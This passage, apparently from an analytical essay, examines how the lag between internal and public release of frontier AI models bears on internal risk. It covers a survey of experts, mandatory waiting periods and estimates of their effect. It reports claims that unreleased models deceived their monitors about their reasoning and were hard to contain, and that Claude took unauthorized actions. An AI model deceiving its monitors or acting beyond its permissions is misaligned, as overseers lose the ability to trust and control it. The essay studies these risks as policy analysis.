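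Twenty of the 25 respondents gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would depend on the company. The paper also reports that 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. This does not conflict with the first result, because it is a separate count of a broader expectation.

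| Reason | Direction | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal | 10 |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous or valuable abilities | Internal | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public | 7 |

To explain the computing argument, one participant roughly estimated that $100,000 of computing power might produce AI research worth $1 million in salaries. A company would then lose money by selling that computing power to customers for less than $1 million. A startup founder disagreed because AI companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue.

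The reasons respondents gave are more informative than the proportions. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and ten of those came through recommendations or professional contacts. Claude, an AI model, sorted the answers into categories. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share expecting internal use would run from 27% to 73%.

A participant also described a middle course that would make lags misleading. A company could train a very large model, keep it internal, and sell smaller models trained on its outputs. A dataset of products would then show short lags for the smaller models and omit the most capable one.

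### What a long or short lag can mean

The same lag can result from causes with opposite implications for risk. The table shows only the effect on internal risk and excludes misuse by the public.

| Cause | Effect on the internal lag | Meaning for internal risk | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing, with staff use restricted until it ends | Longer | Lower, because staff use the model less before its faults are known | Dates and results of tests; limits on staff use |
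| Free internal use to gain an advantage | Longer | Higher, because exposure and the gap both grow | Agent-hours by purpose; permissions; share of research the model does |
| Scarce computing power | Longer | Lower if staff also go short, higher if the company saves its chips for research | Division of computing power between customers and research |
| Government hold on release only | Longer | The gap grows while internal use can continue | Terms of the hold; records of staff use |
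| Less testing before release | Shorter | Higher, because faults can go unnoticed in continuing internal use | Time evaluators had; assessments they could not finish |
| Less secrecy | Shorter | Lower, because outsiders see the model sooner and the gap shrinks | Start of internal use; unchanged or stricter testing |
| Later start to internal use | Shorter | Lower, because the model does less work before release | End of training; first day of real work |

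Two models from 2026 illustrate the first two causes. OpenAI restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, so part of the wait before release involved less exposure than the same number of days of unrestricted use would have. Anthropic allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview after a one-day review, so its much longer wait probably involved much more exposure. Outsiders cannot tell how much more without usage figures.

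Government holds can also differ in whom they restrict. The review of GPT-5.6 restricted public access, whereas the export controls on Claude Fable 5 also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that the controls may therefore have reduced internal use as well as delaying public access.

Short lags are just as ambiguous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which makes a short wait look worse. But disclosures about testing are often too vague to compare. miclchen quotes Google's report that outside testers had access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", which could mean a quick check or a thorough one.

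A long lag alone is weak evidence of how freely a developer uses its model internally, and a fact about internal use can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be testing its model carefully or using it freely. If 60% of careful developers and 70% of the others have lags over 100 days, seeing such a lag raises the probability of free use from 50% to only 54%. If the observer then learns that the company tightly limited staff use, as 80% of careful developers do but only 20% of the others, the probability of free use falls to 23%.

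Some harm also happens outside the lag. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Since testing a model does not count as internal deployment, the incident could have happened before any internal lag began. So a developer could postpone internal use, report a short lag and still run dangerous tests.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both giving some models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. With fewer people building products, launches could slip even though more people were working on safety, and an outsider would see only the longer lag.

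In November, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Sources described models that were hard to contain in internal tests and that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

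If the employees are right, a long wait to release these models is also a warning about using them internally. A model that deceives its monitors is dangerous to customers, but staff may give it access to company code and research systems that no customer could provide. Keeping it internal would protect the public from direct misuse, but the first scenario from Stix and colleagues would still be possible. The report, whose many sources are anonymous, supports the claim that the gap is large, but it does not give the dates or test scores needed to estimate the gap or the lag.

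Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. This should have reduced exposure, but how much depends on how many staff kept access and what they used the model for. Meanwhile, Anthropic's pause on general releases was widening the gap between its internal and public models. Its delay to the next pretraining run works against this by slowing internal development. Release dates alone would show the pause but not the delays to internal deployment and pretraining.

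### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei has also proposed delaying one kind of internal use. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff could still use the model for other work, so internal deployment and the internal lag could begin before the wait ends.

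For legislation, Amodei suggests a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities. A government agency could extend the wait. The table shows how many days of capabilities research each wait would leave before general release. It assumes that internal use begins the day training ends and that, without a wait, staff would start capabilities research that day too.

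| Wait before capabilities research | Research days before release, 42-day lag | Research days before release, 105-day lag | Research days before release, 210-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 105 | 210 |
| 14 days | 28 | 91 | 196 |
| 60 days | 0 | 45 | 150 |
| 90 days | 0 | 15 | 120 |

With a 105-day lag, the 14-day wait removes 13% of the research days before release, and a 60-day wait removes 57%. With a 42-day lag and a 60-day wait, the public would get the model 18 days before its developer could use it for capabilities research. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends this order for models that can automate AI research or nearly can.

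The wait could be less effective because it starts only after training ends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment as covering "the first 14 days after training". But Anthropic's staff began using snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before training ended. If the rule does not cover snapshots, staff could use one for capabilities research before the wait begins. Starting the wait at the first snapshot capable of useful research would avoid this, though the company would have to decide which snapshot that was.

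Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would postpone two milestones:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
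| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The estimate for the shorter wait assumes that Anthropic maintains that wait throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a much greater slowdown.

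By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research can continue during the delay, and the delay affects only one training run, whereas a wait applies to every new model. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since six weeks can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a dangerous level of capability.

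Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the proposal to slowing to 85. If Claude went through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, the waits would add at most 84 days. The real delay would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

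Lifland regards the experiment as useful practice for longer waits, but would prefer to limit the computing power companies use for AI research. A wait has less effect if older models can do nearly as much of the work, whereas a limit on computing power constrains both old and new models. Neither measure depends on the release date, so both could reduce internal risk without keeping a finished model from the public.

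Amodei's proposed legislation goes beyond waiting periods. In the passage Lifland quotes, it calls for a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and for the government to be able to block internal deployments as well as public releases. Such rules would address the objection to delaying only public release, because officials could also restrict internal use.

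Outsiders cannot tell from a release date whether a company kept to a 14-day wait. They would need records of when training ended and what staff asked the model to do afterwards. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from organisations including METR and SecureBio "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to usage records, the evaluators could measure the exposure that cannot be worked out from the lag.
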